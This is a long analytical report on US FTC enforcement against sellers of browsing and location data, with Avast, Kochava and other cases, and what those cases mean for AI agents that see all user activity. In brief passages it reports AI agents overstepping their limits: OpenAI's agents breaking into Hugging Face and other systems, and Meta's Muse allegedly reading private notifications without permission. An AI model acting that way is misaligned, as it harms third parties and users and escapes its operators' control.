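# What enforcement against sellers of browsing and location data implies for AI agents that see all user activity

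## How activity data are sold, how US regulators respond, and what AI agents see

Activity data are records of what a person does on a device or where they go, such as the pages they visit, their searches, the contents of their screen and their location. Many companies collect these records to run a service, and some sell them to advertisers, analytics firms, data brokers and other buyers. Data brokers collect or buy personal information and then sell or share it, generally without dealing with the people it describes. Since 2009, regulators, chiefly the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), have acted against companies that secretly collected or sold activity data.

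AI products now read much of the same material. A full-access agent is an AI system that can read everything its user sees in a browser or on a screen, and can often act in the user's accounts, such as by answering email or booking a table. It needs wide access to be useful, so the FTC's older cases may offer guidance. How much they offer depends on how the data trade worked, what the law could do about it, and what data agents receive.

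### How a page visit or a location reaches a buyer

Suppose someone reads a web page about breast cancer. Their browser runs an extension, an add-on program that can see the address of every page the browser loads. The extension sends the address and the time to its maker, which adds them as a row in a table and sells the table. The antivirus company Avast ran a business like this through a subsidiary, Jumpshot, from 2014 to 2020. According to the FTC, Jumpshot's clients included advertising, marketing and analytics companies and data brokers. The FTC said a typical row showed the page visited, the exact time, the type of device and browser, and the person's approximate location, down to the city. Most of the data also included a persistent identifier, a code that stayed the same for one device from row to row.

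Location data usually pass through more companies. An app developer includes another company's code in, say, a weather app, and the code reports the phone's coordinates and its advertising ID, a number that advertising companies use to recognise the phone. A broker then buys the reports, often from an intermediary. *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (Freeman and Bowling, 2026) recounts that Gravy Analytics, a broker that relied on outside suppliers, claimed to process signals from about a billion mobile devices a day. The FTC alleged that Gravy Analytics drew virtual boundaries around places to identify people who attended medical events or visited places of worship, and that it sold groupings of people to companies and government customers.

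Some brokers collect data from advertising auctions instead of buying them from a supplier. When an app has an advertising slot to fill, an exchange runs an automated auction that takes a fraction of a second and sends details of the phone to many potential bidders. Those details can include the phone's advertising ID and location, and the losing bidders receive them too. The FTC accused the broker Mobilewalla of bidding in these auctions, keeping the data even when it lost, and combining them with data from elsewhere to identify the phone's owner.

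A buyer can identify someone even if none of these rows contains a name, because a persistent identifier links all of that person's rows. If the web address in any one row includes a username, the buyer can attach that name to every other row with the same identifier, including the breast cancer page from months before. If no address includes a username, the buyer can match times instead. Suppose a retailer buys a feed covering ten million devices and wants to find a known customer who paid for an order at 20:14 on a Tuesday. Perhaps forty devices in the feed were on the retailer's checkout page in that minute. If the customer orders again nine days later at 07:52, most likely only one of the forty was there both times. Location data make identification even easier, since few people share both a home address by night and a workplace by day.

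The FTC and Avast disagree about how much Jumpshot's buyers re-identified people. WilmerHale's *FTC’s Enforcement Action Against Avast Signals Increased Focus on Consumer Web Data* (2024), a law firm's account of the FTC's allegations, describes buyers who traced identifiable people's browsing and contracts that stated re-identification as the aim. Other contracts restricted re-identification, but allegedly nobody checked whether the buyers complied. Avast responds that it removed names and email addresses from the web addresses, though it concedes that items such as referral IDs may have slipped through. It also says it knows of no buyer who tried to re-identify its customers. Avast settled, so no court resolved the dispute. If the FTC is right that nobody checked compliance, Avast's not knowing of any attempt is weak evidence that there was none.

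### What the FTC can do about it

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so the FTC relies mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception is a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. For example, a company might advertise a privacy tool and sell its users' browsing history without telling them. Even without deception, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

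Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, applied that test to the Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla cases of December 2024 in a statement that Freeman and Bowling quote. He reasoned that precise location reveals people's most private affairs, so selling it in a form that can be traced to an individual creates an obvious risk of substantial injury. People could not avoid this injury because the auctions took place without their knowledge or control, and the benefits did not outweigh it because anonymised data would still have been valuable to advertisers. Ferguson disagreed with other parts of the two cases. He saw no basis for treating indefinite retention as unfair in itself or for objecting to sensitive categories as such. Freeman and Bowling note that Republican commissioners tend to use unfairness sparingly, so his agreement on the sale of location data suggests that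 this part of the doctrine is fairly secure.

An FTC case starts with an investigation, in which staff demand documents and answers from the company. If the commissioners think the company broke the law, the agency issues a complaint with its allegations. Most companies in privacy cases then settle by agreeing to a consent order, which sets binding rules for their future conduct, usually without an admission of guilt. The FTC publishes a proposed order and takes public comments for 30 days, after which the commissioners either make it final or withdraw from it, as described in the notice of the Avast settlement (Federal Register, 2024).

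The company is then bound by the order, often for many years. In January 2026 the FTC finalised a 20-year order against General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar over the sale of data on drivers' location and driving behaviour. The company must get affirmative express consent before collecting or sharing such data, meaning a specific, informed and freely given act of agreement, separate from general terms of use. Companies under order must also report on their compliance. Workado, a firm that the FTC accused of overstating how well its software detects AI-written text, must file a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more. If a company breaks its order, the FTC can seek a civil penalty, which is a fine for each violation.

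For most privacy conduct under Section 5, a first offence brings an order, and only a breach of that order can bring a penalty. One justification is that "unfair" is vague, and a company may not learn what it means for its own business until the order arrives. Congress has made exceptions for more specific duties. A company that breaks the FTC's rule on children's online privacy can owe a penalty for a first offence, and Epic Games paid $275 million in such a case in 2022. A newer statute against selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries also carries penalties, but as of April 2026 the FTC had not brought a case under it.

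Until 2021 the FTC got around this problem by suing in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which provides for injunctions, and asking the judge to also make the company repay consumers or give up its profits. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled that Section 13(b) does not authorise such payments. ArentFox Schiff's *Penalty Offense Authority and the Future of FTC Privacy Law*, a law firm's commentary from about 2023, concludes that civil penalties are now the only money the FTC can get. That seems a little too strong, because companies still agree to pay when they settle, although the FTC now has less leverage in negotiating the amount. Avast agreed to pay, as did accessiBe, which paid $1 million in 2025 over claims about its AI accessibility tool.

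The FTC has looked for substitutes. One is model deletion, which makes a company destroy algorithms or products built from wrongly obtained data. Another is a power the agency had left unused since 1978. The FTC sends a company a notice listing practices it has already condemned in a litigated decision, and if the company then knowingly engages in one of them, it can owe a penalty even if it was never under an order itself. When ArentFox Schiff published its commentary, the ceiling was $50,120 per violation and the agency had sent almost 1,900 notices. This power is hard to use for privacy because privacy cases nearly always settle, so they rarely produce litigated decisions. For its first privacy notice, to five tax preparation companies, the FTC relied on a single case from 1975.

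### What full-access agents receive

The products change quickly. OpenAI's AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas, lasted less than a year. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that it was due to close on 9 August 2026 and that its ability to browse on the user's behalf would move into the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser is gone.

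The access continued after the browser ended. According to OpenAI, an extension now lets ChatGPT work inside a person's ordinary Chrome, including on sites where they are already signed in. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, a guide for the company's coding agent, listed permissions that included reading and changing all data on all websites, and access to the browsing history of every device on which the user had signed in to Chrome. An extension with those permissions has the same position in the browser as Avast's did, and it can pass on the text of a page as well as its address. By default, OpenAI's software asks the user before it uses each new website, and it asks every time before it uses the browsing history. OpenAI stores the page text, screenshots and other content that enter the agent's working context, but keeps no separate full record of what happens in Chrome.

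Another ChatGPT feature, the cloud browser, runs on a remote computer and does not access the tabs, history or logins in the user's own browser, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Since 25 August 2026, users have been able to sign it in to their accounts. The model never sees the password, but the session stays open for later tasks. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* notes that the cookie for such a session is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor.

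OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called "dots", on 29 September 2026 for subscribers to some of its more expensive plans. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each dot has its own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, the owner's laptop. When a dot has no task, it reads through the connected apps to find ways to help, but it cannot send or change anything during that time.

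Meta's Muse, which came out in the US on 8 September and is mostly free, also runs on a dedicated cloud computer. In *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Grantham-Philips (2026) reports that columnist Jason Aten found Muse monitoring the notifications on his Mac, including private messages, and said he had never allowed it. Meta's spokesperson replied that this access is entirely opt-in and requires two settings. In October, Apple announced new controls for its Mac operating system because agents were accessing mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding, though it named no product.

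Other tools build a lasting memory of what the user does. Microsoft's Recall saves periodic snapshots of the screen on certain Windows PCs for the user to search later. ChatGPT's Computer History records input events, while Chronicle, the feature it replaced, captured the screen, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*. OpenAI says Computer History is off by default for business users. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the memories it produces are unencrypted text files, which other programs running under the same Mac account may be able to open.

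*Activity Frames* (Iyamu, 2026) gives one measure of how much a machine can learn from a record like that. It captured the screen activity of one professional, its author, over 51 active days. Each row held a time, an application, a window title and, for browsers, a web address, at roughly two thousand rows a day. A simple program that used no AI condensed a day into a block of text 86 times smaller. A sample entry shows 18 minutes on LinkedIn, with a search for people, one named person's profile and 214 keystrokes. An AI agent that read the block answered questions about the day with 98.4% accuracy. The data come from one person, so the exact figure may not hold for others. But a time and a web address are the core of what Jumpshot sold, and screen capture adds every other program on the machine.

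Where the processing happens differs a good deal from product to product:

| Product | On the user's device | On the company's computers | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Nothing from the user's own browser | Pages, cookies, signed-in sessions | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT in Chrome | The browser and its logged-in accounts | Page text, screenshots and other content used in a task | OpenAI |
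| Computer History | Event files for up to 48 hours; memory files until the user deletes them | Event files during processing, and afterwards only if the law requires it | IT Brief New Zealand |
| Dots | The laptop, with permission | The agent's own computer, with access to connected apps | Riley |
| Recall | Snapshots and their analysis | No snapshots by default; some related features send data out | Chung and Badhe |

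The last row comes from *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026), which reviewed Microsoft's public documents as of July 2026. Microsoft states that storing and analysing snapshots involves no cloud processing. But data can leave the device by separate routes, through requests for information about web pages, screenshots that users submit as feedback, diagnostics and the Copilot assistant. Chung and Badhe work for Google, a competitor, and did not test the software. They are still right that local processing determines where the computation happens, but not what the assistant may combine, keep or pass on.

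People draw three different conclusions from these facts. Some think the FTC's existing tools fit well enough, because a company that promises privacy and then sells what its agent saw has done what Avast did, and the FTC can put it under the same kind of order. Others object that the penalties in such orders come late or never, and they want the law to forbid certain uses of activity data outright, even if the user has agreed to them. A third group thinks the comparison with data brokers is misleading, because a broker has no relationship with the people in its files, while an agent reads its user's screen to do a job the user gave it. In their view, rules written for brokers could severely limit agents without making anyone safer.

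## The case for governing agents through existing consumer-protection orders

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that this was not the time for new AI laws. He argued that consumer protection and product liability law already apply to AI, and that lawmakers should consider new powers only if those laws prove insufficient, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, a column for an association of privacy professionals. Ferguson also thinks it makes no difference that agents act on their own. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

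He was mostly talking about agents that had broken into other people's computer systems. But the argument also applies to agents that read their users' screens, and it may be stronger there, because the FTC has already dealt with several companies that misused activity data. Rapid product changes also support the argument. ChatGPT Atlas closed within a year, and its access to people's browsing moved to an extension. A statute written for AI browsers might not have covered that extension. Section 5 isn't limited to particular technologies, and an order still binds a company when it changes products.

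### How Avast sold the browsing it promised to protect

Avast is the closest precedent because it had software on people's own computers and a reason to look at what they did there. An extension that warns about dangerous websites has to check the addresses its user visits. According to the FTC, Avast told people who searched for its extensions that the extensions would "block annoying tracking cookies that collect data on your browsing activities". Avast also advertised that its desktop software would stop "anyone and everyone" from getting to the user's computer.

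According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024), the extensions and antivirus programs recorded the address of each page, the addresses of resources that loaded in the background, the user's search queries, and the values of cookies that other companies had placed on the computer. In 2013 Avast bought Jumpshot, then a rival antivirus firm, and a year later relaunched it as an analytics company. Jumpshot sold browsing data to more than 100 customers, including consulting firms, investment companies and individual brands, for tens of millions of dollars in gross revenue. By 2020 it held more than eight petabytes (eight million gigabytes) of browsing information.

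Under a 2017 contract, Jumpshot supplied the advertising conglomerate Omnicom with an "All Clicks Feed", which The Record describes as every address clicked during a person's browsing session, for about $2 million a year. The feed covered half of Avast's customers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Mexico, Australia, Canada and Germany. Omnicom could combine it with data brokers' records on individual people. MediaPost reports that the contract let Omnicom translate Jumpshot's identifiers into those of the broker Neustar and match them with LiveRamp, a company that links records about the same person. Omnicom could also license products derived from the raw data to its own customers, so more companies could benefit from the data than Jumpshot's 100 buyers.

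Jumpshot had a different arrangement with the advertising data company Lotame. Jumpshot took a share of what Lotame earned by targeting audiences built from the browsing data, so it made more money when advertisers used those audiences more.

Avast told its users little about this. According to WilmerHale, the FTC alleged that until 2018 Avast's privacy policy mentioned no outside access to browsing data except by law enforcement and service providers. On its web forum, Avast said it aggregated the data so that no one could trace it back to a person. The FTC said this was false, and that people had to seek out a rather technical forum to read it. Users could install some of the products without seeing any notice about data collection.

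Avast closed Jumpshot after the FTC sent it a civil investigative demand, the agency's equivalent of a subpoena. AVG's *Information Regarding Avast's Settlement with the FTC*, a notice from one of Avast's own brands, dates the closure to January 2020. The FTC announced its complaint in February 2024 and finalized the settlement that June. Avast paid $16.5 million and accepted a 20-year order that, among other things, bans it from selling browsing data collected through its own products for advertising.

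The complaint had three counts:

- **Unfairness.** Avast collected browsing information, stored it indefinitely in detailed form and sold it, without adequate notice and without consent.
- **Deception by omission.** Avast said its software would stop the collection and sale of browsing data, and failed to disclose properly that it collected and sold them itself.
- **Deception by false statement.** Avast said it would pass on the data only in aggregate and anonymous form.

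Both deception counts depend on what Avast told people. If it had advertised its software as a plain virus scanner and said nothing about privacy, the FTC would have struggled to bring them. The FTC could still have brought the unfairness count, which requires only the conduct, the lack of notice and consent, and an injury. The difference matters for agents because an AI company can decide how much it promises.

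Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, defended the unfairness count in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024), which two other commissioners joined. She called browsing data "intrinsically sensitive" and said they deserve heightened protection. A list of visited websites can reveal someone's romantic interests, money troubles, job rejections or gambling addiction. Khan concluded that businesses may be breaking the law if they sell or share browsing history without people's affirmative permission. She placed Avast in a series with earlier cases on location, health information, and biometric data such as faces and children's voices. She argued that together these cases establish that a business by default cannot sell people's sensitive data or disclose them for advertising.

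This is the broadest claim in the FTC's favour, but its legal weight is modest. A commissioner's statement is not a rule, and Khan no longer runs the agency. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak had joined the FTC by the final vote on Avast but did not participate, so the vote doesn't show whether they agreed with Khan about browsing data. The evidence that the FTC's current leadership accepts similar reasoning comes from location cases.

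### The location brokers

Most location brokers never deal with the people they track, so the FTC has few promises to hold them to. In 2024 it settled with four brokers. It based its complaints against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla on unfairness.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the order bans |
|---|---|---|
| X-Mode Social and its successor Outlogic (January 2024) | Sold precise location data that could reveal visits to sensitive places, without making sure that people had agreed | Selling or sharing sensitive location data |
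| InMarket (January 2024) | Collected location through its own apps, and through code it supplied to other apps, without properly informing people | Selling or licensing any precise location data |
| Gravy Analytics (December 2024) | Bought location data without verifying consent, and sold lists of people based on the places they had visited | Selling, disclosing or using sensitive location data, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement |
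| Mobilewalla (December 2024) | Kept data from advertising auctions, including ones it lost, and used them to identify and profile people | Selling sensitive location data; collecting data from advertising auctions for any purpose except taking part in them |

InMarket's order is the strictest on sales because it covers all precise location data. The other orders mainly restrict data about sensitive places, such as clinics and churches.

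*The FTC and the future of third-party due diligence*, by Eisler, Hahn and Mu, concludes that the FTC now expects companies to check whether people consented to the collection of the data they buy. Eisler and Hahn are lawyers at the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group whose members would have to do the checking, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the duty. The paper quotes Ferguson's opinion in the December cases that brokers "cannot avoid liability by turning a blind eye" to the strong possibility that consumers never agreed. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that bought recordings of people's screens to train an agent presumably could not simply rely on the seller's word that everyone had agreed.

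### Kochava and whether losing privacy is an injury

All these companies settled, so no judge decided whether the FTC was right about the law. Kochava, a mobile analytics company and data broker in Idaho, fought the agency for almost four years. Its case produced the most useful court rulings for applying unfairness law to AI agents.

The FTC sued Kochava in August 2022 for selling phones' coordinates together with their advertising IDs. It argued that buyers could use the combination to identify people who had been to places such as abortion clinics. According to the FTC, this injured people by exposing them to harms such as discrimination, stigma or violence, and the loss of privacy was itself an injury, even if no further harm followed.

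Judge Lynn Winmill dismissed the complaint on 4 May 2023, according to a law firm's analysis by Holt Ryan, Cooke and colleagues. He found both accounts legally plausible but thought the FTC had not alleged enough facts. It had said only that buyers could identify and harm people, when it had to claim a "significant risk" that they would. He also thought the loss of privacy was too slight to count as substantial. Part of the problem was that location supports only weak inferences, since a phone at a cancer clinic may belong to a patient or a repair worker.

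The FTC filed a much longer complaint in June 2023. It now described four products:

- Kochava's location feeds allegedly covered 125 million monthly users and recorded each device more than 90 times a day on average, to within ten metres.
- A second product held profiles of over 300 million people, with up to 300 data points each, such as name, ethnicity and number of children.
- A third showed what people did in more than 275,000 apps, including how long they spent in each and how much money.
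- Kochava also sorted people into "audience segments", such as expecting parents.

According to the FTC, a customer could combine these products to learn the name and home address of a woman who visited a particular building, and whether her phone had an app for identifying cancer symptoms. Kochava denies this, saying that the products are separate, that nothing links them, and that no customer can buy all of the data.

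Winmill let this version proceed on 3 February 2024. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024), he reasoned that invasion of privacy is a long-recognised kind of injury, so the only remaining question was whether this one was big enough. He found that it plausibly was, in both quantity and quality. Kochava allegedly sold comprehensive collections that included its own conclusions about people, while an ordinary seller might offer scattered facts that a buyer could lawfully get elsewhere. He also cited an appeal court's view that small harms to many people can add up to a substantial injury.

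Two of Winmill's other points also apply well to agents. He relied on a 2020 appeal ruling against Facebook, whose users alleged that it had tracked their browsing across other websites and compiled it into profiles. The appeal court held that this was plausibly a "highly offensive" invasion of privacy. So although Kochava's case began with location, part of the reasoning comes from browsing. Winmill also rejected Kochava's defence that any harm would come from unknown third parties, because a company can cause an injury under Section 5 by creating a significant risk of it, even if someone else does the harm.

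Kochava had moved its broker business into a subsidiary, Collective Data Solutions, which the FTC added to the case in July 2024. Kochava then asked for dismissal a third time, and Winmill refused in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025). Kochava argued that the law covers only tangible injuries, citing a 1993 Senate report that says emotional impact alone does not make a practice unfair. Winmill replied that the statute requires injury to be "substantial", not "tangible". He added that a loss of privacy, unlike hurt feelings, is not merely subjective.

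Kochava also argued that a practice is unfair only if, besides meeting the statute's test, it violates a well-established legal policy. The federal appeal court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama had taken that position in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). Judge Winmill declined to follow it because the statute contains no such requirement. If the FTC sued an AI company in one of those three states, the company might have a defence that Kochava lacked in Idaho.

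On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume that the FTC's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they add up to a plausible claim, so Winmill never found that Kochava had injured anyone. He also described the FTC's theories of harm as "somewhat novel", and other courts are free to disagree with him. Still, the rulings give the FTC a reasoned answer to the objection that nobody can show financial loss or physical injury.

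The FTC settled the case, filing the settlement with the court on 4 May 2026 after a 2-0 vote under Ferguson. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the companies neither admit nor deny the allegations and that the order lasts ten years from the date the court enters it. The order bars them from selling or disclosing data on visits to places such as medical facilities, religious organisations and shelters. The one exception allows a company to disclose such data if it has a direct relationship with the consumer concerning that place, has affirmative express consent, and uses the data to provide a service the consumer directly asked for.

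White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data* stresses that the order does not accept passive or implied agreement as consent. Closing or muting a notice does not count, nor does clicking through an interface that undermines the person's ability to choose.

The order's exception supports governing agents this way, although critics see gaps in the order. Someone who asks an agent to book a fertility clinic appointment has a direct relationship with the agent's provider and has requested the service. If the provider also gets proper consent, a rule modelled on this order would let the agent send the clinic's address to a taxi company but bar the provider from selling it to an advertiser. The FTC would not need a new distinction to separate the two uses.

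### Applying the cases to an agent

Suppose a company offers an AI browser that reads every page its user opens. It promises never to sell what it sees, then sells an advertising firm a feed of page visits with persistent identifiers. Section 5 clearly covers this company, even if it is foreign or is not a data broker. Avast was not a data broker in the usual sense, since people chose and installed its software themselves, and the FTC treated Avast's British and Czech companies and Jumpshot as a single enterprise under its authority. The promise in this example is deceptive because it was false and would matter to users, so the FTC would not have to prove a substantial injury.

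AI companies make many promises that the FTC could test like this. OpenAI, for example, says it keeps no separate full record of what happens in Chrome when ChatGPT works there. The FTC could check a statement like that against the data on a company's servers to see whether the company kept such a record anyway.

If the company made no promise and its privacy policy doesn't mention the sale, the FTC could still allege deception by omission, but unfairness seems the more natural charge. Under Winmill's reasoning, the sale could be a substantial injury, and the agent's records would probably make a stronger case than Kochava's did. Kochava allegedly had to infer an illness from an app someone used or a place they visited, whereas an agent that handles email can read a letter from an oncologist. Users also could not reasonably avoid the sale, because they didn't know about it.

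On the remaining question of benefits, a company would surely point out that millions of people find its agent useful. Kochava similarly cited its location data's benefits to consumers. Winmill answered that the FTC wanted safeguards for certain sensitive data, not the closure of the whole analytics business, so he weighed the injury against the benefits of that narrow subset. By the same logic, a court would consider the benefits of selling the browsing feed, not the usefulness of the agent.

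The argument is weaker if the company sells nothing. It might keep every page its users open and train its next model on them, or use them to choose its own advertisements. If it told users it would not do this, that is ordinary deception. If it said nothing, there is little precedent for a case against it. The unfairness count against Avast combined collection, indefinite storage and sale, and because Avast settled, nobody knows whether collection and storage alone would have been enough. Ferguson's refusal to treat indefinite retention as unfair in itself suggests that the present FTC might not bring a case on those grounds. If the company disclosed the practice and users agreed, the orders described here give little basis for objecting.

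The FTC might stretch the concept of deception to cover some of this. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI developers that steer their models towards goals users don't expect. According to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), the theory is that companies market AI products as helpful, so consumers expect accurate answers, and steering the answers without saying so is likely to deceive them. One could similarly argue that people expect an agent to work only for them, so a provider deceives them if it uses what the agent sees for its own ends without clearly disclosing it.

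Keith Fentonmiller, writing in Techdirt, thinks the proposal is bad law. He objects that it identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer, and that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what its model says. The free-speech objection applies less obviously to a rule on what a company does with its users' records. The objection about missing evidence is harder to answer. If the FTC has to infer a promise from the word "helpful", a court may well ask whether anyone understood it that way. That theory seems too uncertain to rely on for agents, and it isn't needed when a company has plainly broken a promise.

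### What the FTC has done about AI developers so far

The FTC has used Section 5 against AI companies, mostly over exaggerated claims. DoNotPay, for instance, had advertised a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human professional. In September 2025 the agency also ordered seven companies with chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to answer questions about how their products affect children. It used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose.

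In summer 2026 the FTC opened an investigation that could lead to enforcement. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other incidents followed. On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each was more than 50 pages long and asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency confirmed that it was looking into possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It told Curi that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*,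 2026).

A lawyer would collect marketing materials and privacy policies to compare a company's promises with its conduct, as the FTC did with Avast. Zweifel-Keegan also mentions reports that the inquiry covers the handling of consumer data. But the hacking incidents prompted the inquiry, and a request for privacy policies may be routine in an investigation this broad. None of the reports indicates that the FTC is asking what agents do with the contents of their users' screens.

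Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need detailed, unalterable logs showing who authorised an agent's task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. For an agent that works in someone's browser, such a log would make it easier to check whether the company kept its promises. It would also be another record of the user's activity that the company would have to protect.

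The FTC's approach to AI can change quickly. In 2024, Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that unfairness requires proof of a substantial injury, and that the FTC should not punish a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. By the end of 2025, Ferguson was chairman and the FTC had vacated the order. He would probably be less hesitant to act against a company that sold its users' activity data, because he accepted that selling traceable location data creates an obvious risk of injury, and because the seller in such a case is the wrongdoer. But an AI company deciding today what to do with its data cannot be sure how the next chairman will read the same statute.

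State enforcement offers some protection if federal policy changes. Eisler and colleagues note that state attorneys general have similar powers over unfair and deceptive practices, and some have used them against the data trade. On the day the FTC sent its October demands, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

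As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have issued any order over an agent reading its user's activity. The closest may be its August orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay $930,000 in total. The FTC (2026) alleged that the firms had deceived customers by falsely claiming to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". Because the case was about overselling a product, it offers little guidance on what a company may do with activity data that its agent actually collects.

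## The case that these orders are too weak and the law should forbid more

Even some supporters of the FTC's goals criticize the Kochava settlement. Three former officials wrote *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement* in the Yale Journal on Regulation: Stephanie Nguyen, former chief technologist of the FTC; Robin Moore, its former principal deputy general counsel; and Seth Frotman, former general counsel of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They call the case a victory because it helps establish that losing privacy is an injury. But they think the order leaves Kochava too much freedom, and that regulators should ask who collects and uses people's data as well as who sells it.

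Other critics doubt that case-by-case orders can work. Senator Ron Wyden found in 2020 that X-Mode was selling location data to military clients through defence contractors, but the FTC didn't act until January 2024. Wyden welcomed the action, but told The Record that the agency shouldn't have to play "data broker whack-a-mole" and that Congress should pass a privacy law. An article for the IAPP (2018), an association of privacy professionals, argued that consent orders are really contracts, in which a company's lawyers negotiate each clause to limit its scope. It said a company gets one free "bite at the apple", and perhaps another if its next violation falls outside the order. It also complained that the outside reviews are weak and mostly secret, so that groups like the Electronic Privacy Information Center had to file freedom of information requests to get even heavily redacted copies.

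The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026) extends the argument to AI agents. In a working paper, the group says that agents need unprecedented amounts of personal data, that users may not know how much data an agent collects or how it collects it, and that existing federal and state laws are insufficient.

The criticism that enforcement is slow is easy to support. The FTC brought its complaint against Avast four years after Jumpshot closed, and refunds to customers went out on 2 December 2025, according to PPC Land. The Kochava case took almost four years, while ChatGPT Atlas lasted less than a year.

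### How the 2026 order differs from the 2024 order

X-Mode's terms are in the FTC's *Decision and Order*, and Kochava's are in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026). The two orders share much of their wording, so the changes are easy to see.

| | X-Mode, 2024 | Kochava, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive locations on both lists | Medical facilities, religious organisations, schools and childcare, services for homeless people and survivors of domestic violence | The same |
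| Sensitive locations on one list only | Prisons, union offices, ethnic associations, services for refugees and immigrants | Military and federal law enforcement sites |
| Banned for data on visits to those places | Selling, sharing, disclosing or "otherwise" using them | Selling, sharing or disclosing them |
| Collection | None without a record of consent | No direct ban |
| Retention | As long as the purpose reasonably requires, never indefinitely | Until a deadline the company sets; no indefinite retention of new types of data |
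| Models and audience lists built from data obtained without consent | The company must destroy them | No such duty |
| Length of the order | 20 years | 10 years |

Kochava's list of sensitive locations includes schools and childcare, as X-Mode's does, although Nguyen, Moore and Frotman say it leaves them out. The other omissions are real. Kochava's order also lacks X-Mode's requirement to take steps to stop customers from linking its data to LGBTQ+ venues or protests, or using the data to find out where someone lives.

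The former officials think any such list misses part of the danger. A stalker can learn a woman's routine from a week of her visits to coffee shops, without knowing that she went to a shelter. The officials want enforcers to investigate the sale of all precise location data, an approach closer to the FTC's order against InMarket.

They also object that the 2026 order no longer bans the use of sensitive location data, and fear that Kochava could keep profiling people with data it obtained without their consent. Other clauses in the order seem to prevent most of this. Kochava and its subsidiary may use location data from suppliers only after confirming that people consented. The companies must also de-identify older data collected without consent or make it non-sensitive.

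The order still allows X-Mode to use sensitive location data internally when people have given some form of consent, but only to provide a service the person directly requested or to convert the data into something less sensitive. This exception may affect relatively few people in a broker's case, but it could affect nearly everyone who uses an agent, because people install the agent themselves and grant it permissions before it starts work.

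The retention clause has a similar weakness. Kochava's subsidiary must publish a deadline for deleting each type of data and meet it. But for data it already collects, the deadline doesn't have to be tied to the reason for collecting the data. A deadline of 50 years would apparently comply. X-Mode, by contrast, would have had to explain why it needed the data for that long.

The newer order is stricter in some small ways. Kochava's subsidiary must review its list of sensitive locations every three months, while X-Mode must do so every six. The subsidiary must also start removing sensitive data within two days of finding that people did not consent. Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the settlement is largely in line with earlier ones, with "perhaps some narrowed relief". That seems fair for a location broker, but the clauses missing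 from the newer order matter more for a company that keeps its data and builds products from it.

The changes may be partly because Kochava fought in court for years and X-Mode did not. But they also fit Andrew Ferguson's views. In 2024 he wrote, in a passage that Proskauer quotes, that the FTC Act prohibits "the collection and subsequent sale" of precise location data without consent. He also objected to treating indefinite retention as unfair in itself, which could explain the weaker retention clause. Nguyen and her co-authors say the older protections had bipartisan support, but this is doubtful for X-Mode's order, which passed 3-0. The FTC recorded that the two Republicans, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, did not participate.

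This supports the critics' broader argument that the law should forbid more, because a statute would be harder to change than the FTC's approach. If the protections in an order depend on who runs the FTC that year, neither a company nor its users can tell from past orders what the company may do with activity data.

### Profiling people without selling their data

Nguyen, Moore and Frotman argue that "data brokers do not have to sell data to abuse it". A company can sort people into groups such as "Medicare Interest" and use the groups to decide which adverts, offers or prices those people see, without giving the data to anyone else.

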